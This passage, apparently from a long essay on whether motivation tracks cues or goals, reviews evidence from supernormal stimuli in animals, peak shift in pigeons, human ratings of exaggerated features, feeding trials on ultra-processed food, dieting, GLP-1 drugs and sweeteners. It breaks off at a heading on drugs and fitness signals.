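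Imitation could account for part of this. People may want two children because their friends have two, and use the pill because their friends do. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* divides the evolutionary explanations of small families into those about how low fertility began, how it spread and how it persists. Copying could matter a good deal to the spread. But it seems to explain where the goal came from better than how people carry it out. A woman who gets the idea of a two-child family from her neighbours still has to work out when to stop taking the pill.

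Planning also has limits. The pill fails more often in ordinary use than in perfect use, largely because people forget it, and couples who intend to use a condom sometimes don't. An implant or an intrauterine device avoids most of these failures, because a woman makes the decision once, in a doctor's surgery, and her later impulses cannot easily undo it. Someone who chooses an implant for this reason has predicted how she will behave when aroused or in a hurry, and has chosen a method that works without her having to change that behaviour.

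Contraception is much weaker evidence about the sex drive itself. The pill prevents pregnancy but leaves the pleasure, so a person who wants sex for pleasure will continue for the same reason as before. We would expect the same behaviour whether desire is a response to cues or the pursuit of an enjoyable outcome. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the cue is still present, or even exaggerated, but the person no longer wants what it leads to.

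## Exaggerated cues in animals and people

Exaggerated cues can help show whether a desire follows a cue or an outcome. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied many of these in the mid-twentieth century. He offered dummy eggs to songbirds whose own eggs were small, pale and speckled. The birds preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black spots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

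A bird that chose by outcome would sit on the egg it expected to hatch, while one that chose by stored responses to size and colour would sit on whichever object triggered those responses most strongly. A choice between a real egg and an exaggerated dummy can distinguish these two explanations, unless the bird somehow believes the dummy is especially likely to hatch.

### Model beaks for gull chicks

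The best-known work is on herring gull chicks, which peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes an early test in which the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the patch painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and at the red rubber soles of shoes.

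Tinbergen then tried cardboard heads with patches of various colours. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the experiment as showing that they prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to having presented the red patch more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. His accounts also changed over the years. Machteld (2013), a biologist and former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate of Leiden University, recalls that Tinbergen's old data sheets turned up at Leiden and that ten Cate found they did not match the published versions. In a news report reposted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, ten Cate says that many small changes added up to a large one.

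ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it again failed to come first. When they showed every colour equally often, which Tinbergen had later described doing but never did, red won. The chicks had been losing interest in the model they saw most. Tinbergen was therefore right about red, though his data had not shown it.

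The supernormal result comes from separate experiments that Tinbergen published with Albert Perdeck in 1950. They showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered heads. The strongest stimulus they found was a thin red rod that tapered to a point, with three white bands near the end.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested such a rod on a closely related species. The 31 chicks, on average 23 hours old, had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. They pecked at the rod 21.7 times in 30 seconds, 27% more than at a card model of an adult's head (17.1 times). The rings mattered a great deal. Ten other chicks, given a choice between two red strips, pecked 16.3 times at the one with three white stripes (each 3 mm wide) and 1.4 times at the plain one.

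More exaggeration did not always produce more pecking. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Not all gulls peck more at a longer, thinner bill, either. In Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, nine chicks pecked 20.7 times a minute at a very long, thin bill and 26.8 times at a standard one. However, Ross-Smith cites later work by Hailman in which laughing gulls did show a supernormal response.

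The rod may not even be an exaggerated bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, so the red patch looks long and narrow. But when Ross-Smith made a model of that view, the chicks pecked at it no more than at the ordinary profile. The rod may instead resemble food, since worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed. Earlier researchers had noticed that gull chicks call to model heads but peck hard at rods while staying fairly quiet. Ross-Smith found some support for the food explanation but could not rule out a third, that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

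All three explanations are compatible with motivation being a bundle of heuristics. If the chick takes the rod for food, the rod triggers a different disposition from the one that makes it beg, but the chick is still responding to a few features. It has had no chance to learn what any of those features lead to.

### Beetles and wasps

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles at Dongara in Western Australia. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that Gwynne and Rentz put four of the short brown bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in all.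 None left until the researchers removed it, even though ants were biting one male's genitals.

The bottles had been dry for a long time, so beer was not the attraction. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggest that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from its small raised bumps, which look something like a female's wing covers. This brief field observation of a handful of insects shows that a bottle is enough to trigger mating and to keep it going even when that is bad for the male. It does not show that males prefer bottles to females, because nobody gave them a choice between the two.

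It could also be explained by false belief, since a male that wanted to mate with a female and mistook the bottle for one would hold on too. An insect that fails to use what it can perceive is better evidence, and Tinbergen's 1948 review describes one, the digger wasp *Philanthus*, which hunts honeybees to feed its larvae. The wasp can smell a bee from at least a metre away, and it uses smell to find a bee that it has killed and dropped. Yet a hunting wasp flies past a hidden bee less than 5 cm away. It stops and hovers downwind only when it sees something moving that is about the size of a bee. The scent of a bee then makes it leap, and it probably has to feel the prey before it stings. In experiments by Tinbergen and others, wasps hovered near a moving stick and seized one that had been in a tube with dead bees, but they did not sting it.

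A wasp that represented the outcome "bee caught" and worked out how to reach it would follow the smell. Tinbergen concluded from cases of this kind that each inborn reaction has its own releasing mechanism and responds to only a few signs, which is almost the definition of a heuristic bundle. He limited this conclusion to inborn behaviour and thought that learned reactions often depend on far richer situations.

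### Why a response can peak beyond the natural cue

Selection can adjust a response only over the range of things ancestors met. Suppose male beetles that pursued larger, shinier females left more offspring. Selection would favour a response that increased with size and shine across the range of real females. It would not affect how males responded to objects twice as large and shiny until such objects appeared. If the simplest nervous system that responds correctly to real females also responds more strongly as size and shine increase beyond that range, males will respond more strongly to a large, shiny bottle than to a female.

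The way cues combine can strengthen this effect. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and are more likely to chase one that is dark, fluttering or close. In Tinbergen's account, researchers could make a smoothly gliding white model more attractive by either painting it dark or making it flutter, and the two changes worked about equally well. The effects of the cues seem to add up, so an artificial object that combines several strong cues can provoke a stronger response than any real one, even if the combination looks absurd to us.

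Learning produces a similar effect, which psychologists call peak shift. An animal earns food for responding to one stimulus and nothing for responding to a similar one. Afterwards it often responds most to a stimulus it has never seen, which differs from the unrewarded stimulus even more than the rewarded one does. Kenneth Spence's 1937 explanation was that reward attracts the animal to the rewarded stimulus and similar stimuli, non-reward inhibits its responses to the unrewarded stimulus and similar stimuli, and the animal acts on the difference between the attraction and the inhibition.

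Take a pigeon that gets food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green, and none for pecking at 560 nm. Give both curves a bell shape with a standard deviation of 20 nm, and make the attraction 100 units high and the inhibition 70. The tendency to peck at a light of wavelength x is then

net(x) = 100 × exp(−(x − 550)² / 800) − 70 × exp(−(x − 560)² / 800)

which gives these values:

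| Wavelength (nm) | Attraction | Inhibition | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 32 | 9 | 23 |
| 530 | 61 | 23 | 38 |
| 540 | 88 | 42 | 46 |
| 550 | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| 560 | 88 | 70 | 18 |

Net value is highest at about 540 nm, a colour for which the bird has never been rewarded. Moving from 550 to 540 nm reduces attraction by 12 units but inhibition by 19, so net value rises. Moving on to 530 nm reduces attraction by 28 units and inhibition by only 20, so net value falls.

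Harley Hanson ran this experiment with real pigeons and published it briefly in 1957 and more fully in 1959. According to Livesey and McLaren's summary in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (2009), birds trained with food at 550 nm and none at 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, and their pecking dropped sharply by 530 nm. Hanson also found a smaller shift when the unrewarded light was further from the rewarded one. In the formula, moving the unrewarded light to 590 nm also reduces the shift, from nearly 10 nm to about 3 nm.

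Spence's account explains the direction of the shift better than the strength of the response. The heights and widths in this example were chosen to put the peak in the right place, so the match there is unimpressive. The rest of the fit is poorer. The net value in the table falls only from 46 at 540 to 38 at 530, whereas pecking in Hanson's birds dropped sharply. If inhibition is subtracted, pecking at the new peak should also be weaker than it would have been at 550 without inhibition, but Hanson's birds pecked more at their peak than birds trained on 550 alone did.

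A day-old chick has had no such training, so peak shift in the strict sense can't explain its response to the red rod. Some researchers still treat the inborn and learned effects as versions of one phenomenon, because in both cases an animal extends a response beyond the examples that shaped it. The pigeon's examples were lights in a laboratory, and the chick's were the bills and food its ancestors met. In both cases, the peak can move without the animal representing food as an outcome.

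### Babies' faces, high heels and pornography

The human evidence is thinner and consists mostly of ratings. Konrad Lorenz proposed that a round face, a high forehead and big eyes make an infant look cute and prompt adults to care for it. Glocker and colleagues tested this in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking in Adults* (2009). They altered photographs of babies to make the features more or less babyish, and asked 122 students how cute each baby was and how much they wanted to look after it. On both questions, the students rated the more babyish versions higher than the unaltered photographs and the less babyish versions lower.

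This is good evidence that the features cause the response, because each baby served as its own comparison. It is weaker evidence for a supernormal stimulus, because the researchers kept the altered proportions within the normal range for infants so that the pictures would still look like real babies. They showed that the response rises within that range but did not test whether it keeps rising beyond it. The students also only said that they wanted to look after the babies, and none of them had to do so.

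Morris and colleagues (2013), in *High Heels as Supernormal Stimuli*, filmed women walking in flat shoes and in heels, and reduced each film to moving points of light so that viewers could not see the shoes or the body. Both men and women rated the same walkers as more attractive in heels. In heels, the women took shorter steps and their hips rotated and tilted more. Women's walking already differs from men's in these ways. In a second test, viewers more often mistook women for men when the women wore flat shoes.

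The result fits the idea that high heels exaggerate a cue of femininity, and it rules out the simplest alternative, that people just like the look of the shoes. It does not rule out learning, since someone who has grown up seeing women wear heels to parties may have come to find that way of walking attractive. Testing people who have never seen high heels would help separate these explanations.

Artists also exaggerate facial features. Costa and Corazza (2006) measured 776 portraits from the history of art and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips than in photographs of people of the same sex and age. Painters may have done this to flatter their patrons.

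Pornography, the case people mention most often, separates a cue from what it used to indicate, since viewers become aroused by a partner who isn't there. Calling it supernormal implies that it draws a stronger response than a real partner would. That is hard to test fairly, and a film is in some ways the poorer cue, because it has no touch or smell and nobody in it responds to the viewer. But it does exaggerate variety. In laboratory studies, men's arousal declines as they watch the same erotic film again and recovers when the film changes, and the internet can supply new faces indefinitely. The evidence supports a response to images and to novelty, but it does not establish that pornography draws a stronger response than a real partner, in the way that Tinbergen's rod drew a stronger one than the model head.

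The psychologist Deirdre Barrett makes much larger claims in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argues that instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah, and that exaggerated versions of their triggers are a driving force behind obesity and modern warfare. She also argues that television exaggerates the social cues of laughter, smiling faces and attention.

Some of this may be right, and the evidence is better for engineered food than for the rest. But one can call nearly anything popular a supernormal stimulus after the fact. To show that television is one, a researcher would have to name the natural cue, measure how the response varies with it, and show that television produces a stronger response than company does. Ratings of babies and of walking women are far from enough to support a theory of war. A reviewer in the *Wall Street Journal* objected that Barrett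 did not weigh the drawbacks of supernormal stimuli against their often substantial benefits, which is a fair complaint about television. The benefits matter more to the question of how motivation works, because viewers could be watching to get something they want, without any instinct misfiring.

### Does the response survive knowledge?

The title of the last chapter of Barrett's book, "Get Off the Plaster Egg", implies that people can stop responding to an exaggerated cue once they learn what it is. Nobody can tell a beetle that the object beneath it is glass, so with animals it is hard to distinguish a false belief from a response that would continue even if the animal knew the truth. This should be easier with people, because we can tell them the truth and see whether they stop, as a goal pursuer should.

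Livesey and McLaren come closest to testing this in the laboratory, though their task has little to do with desire. They trained Cambridge students to sort two nearly identical shades of green by pressing a left or right key, without telling them that one shade was slightly bluer. They then tested the students without feedback on a wider range, from green to greenish blue. Of the 74 who had learned the task well enough to be counted, 42 could say afterwards how the two shades had differed.

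At first, the 32 participants behaved rather like pigeons. They were most accurate on shades a little beyond the ones they had trained on and less accurate at the extremes, where a rule such as "bluer means left" would have been easiest to apply. This drop in accuracy disappeared as the test went on, presumably because the wider range of shades made the rule obvious. Livesey and McLaren found no such drop at any stage among participants who could name the difference.

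So knowledge can quickly override a cue-driven response in people, even without reward or correction. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers did not control which students noticed the rule, and those who noticed it had also done better in training. The students also had no reason to resist changing their response, since people have no strong desire to press a particular key.

Knowledge seems to change what people do more readily than what they feel. In one illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. Measuring the lines does not make them look equal, but someone who has measured them and cuts a plank to match each will make the planks the same length. Similarly, a student who learned that a researcher had enlarged a baby's eyes in a photograph would probably still find the face cute, but would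 not act as if the photograph needed care. The feeling persists like a heuristic, while the person acts on an accurate view of the situation.

Pornography is harder to interpret because people also act on the feeling. Viewers know they are looking at a screen but carry on. On a simple reading of the test, this puts them in the same category as the beetle.

But a person may knowingly want the experience itself, just as the trainee surgeon may value the taste of sweets more than her health. People pay to be frightened by films even though they know the murderers don't exist. A man who watches pornography may want half an hour of arousal and correctly expect to get it, in which case he has made no mistake that knowledge could correct.

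This reply is sound within limits, and it greatly weakens the simple test, because enjoying an exaggerated cue while knowing what it is does not count against goal pursuit. The enjoyment is still evidence of where the goal came from, since it is hard to explain why anyone would value looking at those particular images without an evolved response to what they depict. But the reply can be used to explain too much. If every case of persistence shows that the person wanted the experience, we could also say that the beetle likes bottles, and the goal-pursuit model no longer predicts anything.

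As with the sweets, we need some separate sign of what the person wants. *Self-reported Addiction to Pornography in a Nationally Representative Sample* (Grubbs, Kraus and Perry, 2019) surveyed 2,075 American adults who used the internet. About 11% of the men and 3% of the women agreed at least to some extent that they were addicted to pornography. Those who agreed tended to watch more of it, but also to be more religious and to disapprove of it more. Some may mean by "addicted" that they often do something they think is wrong, which could be a conflict between two things they want rather than a response outside their control. Most viewers report no such problem, so the reply still applies to them.

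Someone who pays for software that blocks these sites gives clearer evidence, because he has acted on a wish not to watch. If he later watches anyway, his wanting the experience doesn't fully explain it, since he had thought about it in advance and paid to avoid it. Yet he may first have to find another device or work out how to disable the software, which a wasp couldn't do. The cue has revived a desire he had decided not to act on, and he is making plans to satisfy it.

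## Overeating on ultra-processed food

Food allows a cleaner test than pornography because researchers can weigh what people eat and compare it with the energy their bodies use. People who ate to meet their energy needs, and could sense those needs accurately, would take in about the same number of calories whatever the food was like, whereas people who ate in response to cues would eat more when the cues changed, even if their needs stayed the same.

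The cues have changed most in ultra-processed food. The category comes from NOVA, a system for classifying foods by their processing rather than their nutrients. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, most breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine extracts of original foods with additives.

### How a meal starts and stops

An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which increases hunger, but people also start eating because it is one o'clock or because they smell bread. Once they have started, food that tastes good encourages them to continue. Receptors in the stomach wall respond as food stretches it. When food reaches the intestine, cells there release hormones that reduce appetite, including peptide YY and glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1). Over weeks, leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, gives the brain a rough measure of the body's energy stores.

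Stomach stretch depends on the volume of food, and gut hormones take time to build up, so none of these signals gives the brain a running count of calories. This rarely mattered with the foods our ancestors ate, because sweet foods were usually fruits, which also contain water and fibre, and few foods apart from milk were high in both fat and sugar.

*Toward a science-based classification of processed foods to support meaningful research* lists palatability, energy density, portion size and eating speed as the most direct influences on how much people eat at a meal. Manufacturers can change all of these without changing anyone's need for food. They can take out water, so that the same volume of food contains more energy, or soften a food so that people eat it faster.

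Changing the nutrients in ultra-processed food can also affect appetite hormones. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods*, 21 healthy young adults spent 54 hours on each of two ultra-processed diets in a room that measured their energy use. They found the meals equally palatable. When protein supplied 30% of the energy instead of 13%, their blood after meals contained less ghrelin, which increases hunger, and more peptide YY, which reduces it. They also ate 196 fewer calories a day, but still took in 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% more on the other diet.

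### Feeding trials in hospital and at home

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first randomised trial of whether ultra-processed foods make people eat more. Ten men and ten women lived for four weeks on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals in the two diets offered the same calories and nearly the same amounts of sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

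People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, with a standard error of 106. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. All the extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. Yet people rated the two diets about equally pleasant and familiar, and their hunger and fullness ratings did not differ significantly.

The change in body fat fits the difference in calories eaten. An extra 508 kcal a day for 14 days is about 7,100 kcal, roughly the energy in 0.75 kg of fat. People gained 0.4 kg of fat on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.3 kg on the other, a difference of 0.7 kg. Much of the remaining difference in weight was probably water, since they also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet. The effect varied widely between people. Science News reports that some participants ate up to 1,500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed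 diet, while a few had no difference in weight between the two diets.

Most people don't live on a ward, and much ultra-processed food is less nutritious than the food in this trial. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight or obese staff at a London hospital trust, 50 of them women. Each was to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, with a four-week break in between. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guidance, and the researchers did not ask anyone to lose weight.

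People lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Before the trial they got 67% of their energy from ultra-processed food, so the ultra-processed diet mainly improved the nutritional quality of what they ate. That was enough to produce a small loss, so ultra-processed food does not always make people eat more than they did before. The difference between the diets is still in the direction that Hall and colleagues found. Some of it may be due to taste, since people rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower. Ten people dropped out during the minimally processed diet and none during the ultra-processed one.

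Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, conclude that nine randomised trials do not provide adequate evidence that these foods cause obesity. They object that the ward trials were small and short, that their effects on eating were probably temporary, and that no trial in the community has found that people gain weight on the diet higher in processed food.

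The point about time has some support in Hall's data. Intake fell by about 25 kcal a day on the ultra-processed diet, compared with 8 on the unprocessed diet. The gap was still 459 kcal in the second week, but it would have closed after about five weeks if both trends had continued in a straight line. Nobody knows whether they would have. Whether the gap would have closed matters more for obesity than for motivation. If people who report being no hungrier eat several hundred extra calories a day even for two weeks, something other than need is affecting how much they eat.

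### Energy density, eating speed, taste or processing

Hall's two diets had the same energy density only if drinks are included. The ultra-processed food was low in fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, and the weight of the drinks lowered that diet's average energy density. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. Someone who stopped after 500 g of food would therefore have eaten 980 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and 530 kcal on the unprocessed one.

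A second trial on the same ward tried to separate the possible causes. It gave people four diets for a week each, with similar amounts of fat, carbohydrate, protein, sugar, salt and fibre. Two differed in energy density, and one had more of what researchers call hyper-palatable food, meaning food with certain combinations of fat, sugar, starch and salt. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results for 18 of a planned 36 people. The meals had this composition:

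| Diet | Ultra-processed (% of energy) | Hyper-palatable (% of energy) | kcal per gram, without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0 | 53 | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 81 | 55 | 1.01 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 80 | 56 | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 88 | 74 | 1.95 |

Hall reports four differences in intake, of about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 kcal a day. The three smaller differences add up to the largest, as they would if each compared one diet in the table with the next. If so, processing added about 170 kcal when energy density and palatability were low, doubling the energy density added 630 kcal, and the extra hyper-palatable food added 200 kcal. Only the differences of 630 and 1,000 kcal were statistically significant. The figures are provisional and come from half the sample. The test of palatability was also weaker than the test of energy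 density, because even the diets described as "low" in hyper-palatable food got more than half their energy from it.

Eating speed did not differ significantly between these four diets, so it can't explain the results. But it can have a large effect. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 Dutch adults two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed and had the same energy density. One diet consisted of foods with textures that people eat slowly, and the other of foods with textures that people eat fast. Over two weeks on each, people ate 369 fewer kcal a day on the slow diet, with no sign of the gap narrowing. They liked the two diets equally, and their appetite ratings before and after meals were nearly the same on both.

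The researchers told participants that the study was about protein, and only four guessed that it concerned texture or speed, so few can have been trying to produce the result. Fat supplied 33% of the energy in the fast diet and 22% in the slow one, but most of the difference in intake remained after adjusting for this. Several of the researchers have received fees or travel expenses from food companies, which have an interest in showing that texture causes overeating rather than processing. However, the food was weighed before and after each meal, which makes the main figure harder to doubt.

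If energy density is a major cause, appetite partly responds to the bulk of food as a proxy for its energy. If eating speed is a major cause, appetite depends on how long food stays in the mouth, or on hormones that arrive too late to stop a fast eater. Both explanations fit a cue-driven model well, because most people don't think about these properties when deciding whether to eat more. Palatability is less informative, because a person who ate for pleasure would also eat more of a food that tasted better.

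An effect of processing itself would require some further cue that nobody has identified. In *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, Dolan (2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than another meal with nearly identical nutrients. This suggests that the body can respond differently to processing, but it does not show that this makes people eat more. In *Are Ultra-Processed Foods Bad for You?*, Frame describes an argument by Faidon Magkos, Ciarán Forde and a colleague that randomised trials cannot prove that processing itself makes such foods harmful. They may well be right, but a cue-driven model requires only that some property of the food changes how much people eat when their need has not changed.

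### Do people choose what they need?

Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, offer an explanation that treats appetite as more capable. They reanalysed the 2019 trial, with Hall as a co-author, to see how much of each item people ate. Not counting drinks and snacks, people ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took in 330 fewer calories a day. This counts against a simple theory in which people eat a fixed weight of food. It also counts against the theory that slower eating leads to smaller meals, since people ate the unprocessed food more slowly.

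On the unprocessed diet, over half of the food people ate, by weight, had less than 1 kcal per gram. This was mainly fruit and vegetables. They left steak, pasta and cream on their plates. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, which in this diet came mostly from low-energy foods. In the ultra-processed diet, foods such as fortified cereal and pancakes supplied both vitamins and calories, so people didn't need to eat a lot of vegetables such as spinach to get vitamins.

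The reanalysis also found that people combined foods to balance carbohydrate and fat. It measures this with an index,

blend = 1 − |2x − 1|

where x is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat. A food with equal energy from each scores 1, and a food with 80% from carbohydrate scores 0.4. At unprocessed lunches, the foods people ate scored 0.43 on average but the meals they made from them scored 0.74. At ultra-processed lunches the foods already scored 0.65, and the meals 0.82. Better-balanced meals also tended to contain more calories.

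The evidence that people seek vitamins is fairly weak. Participants ate 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad, which looks more like a liking for sweetness. Nobody tested whether people short of a vitamin chose more of the foods that contained it. Putting butter on a potato improves the mix of nutrients, but people may do it just because they like buttered potatoes.

Even if Brunstrom and colleagues are right, they have not shown that people represent good nutrition as a goal. None of the participants could taste folate or calculate a blend index while eating. Their proposal would mean that appetite uses better cues, perhaps ones that people learn from how foods affect them, and would explain why appetite works better with unprocessed food.

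### Dieting and weight regain

People in these trials ate freely, whereas dieters choose a target weight and plan their eating to reach it. Dieters therefore show how well a represented goal can control appetite.

Weight-loss programmes work for a while. In 2001 James Anderson and colleagues combined 29 American studies of structured programmes and found that, after about five years, people had kept off an average of 3 kg, or 23% of what they had lost. A later trial, Look AHEAD, had better results with years of continuing support. It assigned more than 5,000 adults with type 2 diabetes to an intensive programme of diet and exercise or to ordinary education. The intensive group was 8.6% below its starting weight after one year and 4.7% below it after eight, when the other group was 2.1% below.

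People who regain weight after a diet have probably stopped caring about it in some cases, but changes in appetite may also contribute. Priya Sumithran and colleagues (2011) put 50 overweight or obese people on a very-low-energy diet for ten weeks, during which they lost an average of 13.5 kg. A year after the initial weight loss, those who remained in the study still had more ghrelin and reported more hunger than before the diet.

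A study of the diabetes drug canagliflozin suggests how large this effect is. The drug makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, so people lose energy without noticing it or deciding to eat less. From the weight changes of 153 patients over a year, David Polidori, Hall and colleagues (2016) estimated that patients ate about 100 kcal a day more for each kilogram they lost. On this estimate, a dieter who has lost 5 kg has to resist an appetite for about 500 kcal a day more than she used to eat. The estimate relies on a mathematical model and comes from patients with diabetes, so it may not hold for every dieter.

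Dieters are therefore pursuing a goal when they count calories, write shopping lists and join gyms, but for many people these efforts gradually give way to a drive to eat that their reasons for dieting do not weaken. This does not always happen, since half of the intensive group in the Look AHEAD trial still weighed at least 5% less after eight years than at the start.

### Drugs that change appetite

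Trials of GLP-1 drugs come close to an experiment on this conflict. Semaglutide imitates the gut hormone GLP-1 but lasts much longer, so people can inject it once a week. In the STEP 1 trial (2021), 1,961 overweight or obese adults took either semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Both groups received the same regular counselling on diet and exercise. Those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9% of their weight, and those on the placebo lost 2.4%.

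Both groups had volunteered for a weight-loss trial and presumably wanted much the same thing, but their appetites differed. In a smaller trial, John Blundell and colleagues (2017) let 30 people with obesity eat freely after 12 weeks on semaglutide and again after 12 weeks on a placebo. The participants ate 24% less on the drug and reported fewer cravings and better control of their eating. Nausea, a common side effect, probably revealed to many people which treatment they were taking, but it accounts for little of the weight loss in the larger trials.

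The effect depends on continuing the drug. In STEP 4 (2021), about 800 people who had lost 10.6% of their weight in 20 weeks on semaglutide either stayed on it or were switched to a placebo without being told. Over the next 48 weeks, those who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9%, while those on the placebo gained 6.9%. Nothing in the trial gave the placebo group a reason to care less about their weight. They had also practised eating less for 20 weeks, which ought to have helped if the problem were a lack of good habits.

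These results are consistent with the goal-pursuit model, since a planner would also eat less if the drug made hunger less unpleasant. On this account, though, the value she puts on another helping depends heavily on a hormone, and much less on her considered view of what she should weigh.

The decision to take semaglutide is also a plan. Like a woman who chooses a contraceptive implant, someone who starts the drug does not rely on resolve, but the drug also changes her impulse to eat.

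### Sweetness without sugar

Non-caloric sweeteners solve a similar problem by changing the food. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, so a drink needs only a trace of it. Someone who chooses a diet cola wants the taste but has decided against the energy that sweetness used to indicate. Like someone who uses contraception, she knows that two things normally go together and uses a product that separates them.

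If the body counted calories accurately, people who switched to sugar-free drinks would eat more of something else to make up the difference. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) tested this with 641 Dutch children, who drank a 250 ml can each day for 18 months. Half received a drink with 104 kcal of sugar and half a sugar-free one that tasted much the same, and neither the children nor the researchers knew which. The children on the sugar-free drink gained 6.35 kg as they grew and the others gained 7.37 kg, so the sugar-free group evidently did not make up all the missing calories.

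Sugar attracts animals through its effect on the gut as well as its sweet taste. In experiments by Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues (2020), mice given a choice between sugar water and an artificially sweetened drink that they initially liked equally came to prefer the sugar within about two days. Cells in the gut detect the sugar and signal to the brain, and even mice that could not taste sweetness learned the preference. Manufacturers can therefore imitate sugar's taste without triggering the gut signal, which may be why some people find diet drinks a poor substitute.

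In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using these sweeteners to control weight. Short trials tend to find a small weight loss, but in observational studies people who use them weigh more in later years. The observational finding may arise because people who are gaining weight have more reason to buy diet drinks.

### Eating for pleasure

People who eat more than they need may be pursuing pleasure and getting it, as many viewers of pornography are. For example, someone might order dessert after a large dinner, enjoy it and have no regrets.

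Pleasure is a poor explanation of the feeding trials, though. Hall's participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, and Forde's participants liked the fast and slow diets equally. Hall's participants also ate much less food by weight at ultra-processed meals, and ate it faster, so the extra calories did not give them more food to enjoy. With only 20 people, Hall's trial could have missed a small difference in pleasure, but if participants were eating for pleasure, it is odd that an extra 500 kcal a day added so little.

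People also report that they eat in ways they would rather not. In the trial by Dicken and colleagues, participants rated, in a questionnaire about cravings, how hard it was to resist a food they had named themselves. On a 100-point scale, the rating fell by 28 points during the minimally processed diet and by 15 during the ultra-processed one. Someone who simply wanted the food would have no reason to call it hard to resist. Expectation may have influenced the answers, because the ultra-processed food came in branded packaging and participants could have guessed what the study was about.

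Here, as with software that blocks pornography, what people do about a temptation is stronger evidence than their answers to questionnaires. In surveys from 2013 to 2016, about half of American adults said they had tried to lose weight in the previous year. Some now pay hundreds of dollars a month for a drug that makes food less tempting.

A defender of the goal-pursuit model can reply that people's values change from day to day. Our trainee surgeon leaves biscuits off her shopping list on Sunday because she wants to eat less sugar, and on Wednesday night she buys some from a machine at the hospital because she wants them. Each choice serves what she values at the time. This describes her behaviour accurately but doesn't explain why her values changed. She had learned nothing about biscuits since Sunday, but she was tired and had just walked past the machine.

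## Planned effort to obtain tobacco and drugs

The trainee surgeon's lapse needed almost no planning, because biscuits from a hospital machine take a minute to buy. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, could spend most of a day getting tobacco and cannabis. Symons quotes the anthropologist Robert Bailey, who had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back to camp the same day with enough of both for about 12 hours. If the walk back took as long as the walk out, the trip took 11 hours.

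About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, and Bailey reported that it was ruining their health. Men who smoked heavily also turned down chances to earn large amounts of food and goods. Men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less were less likely to get a wife. Some men may therefore have had fewer children because they smoked, although these are only correlations and poverty may have led some men to smoke. The journeys Bailey described were ones he knew some people had made, and they may not have been typical.

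### Drugs and signals of fitness

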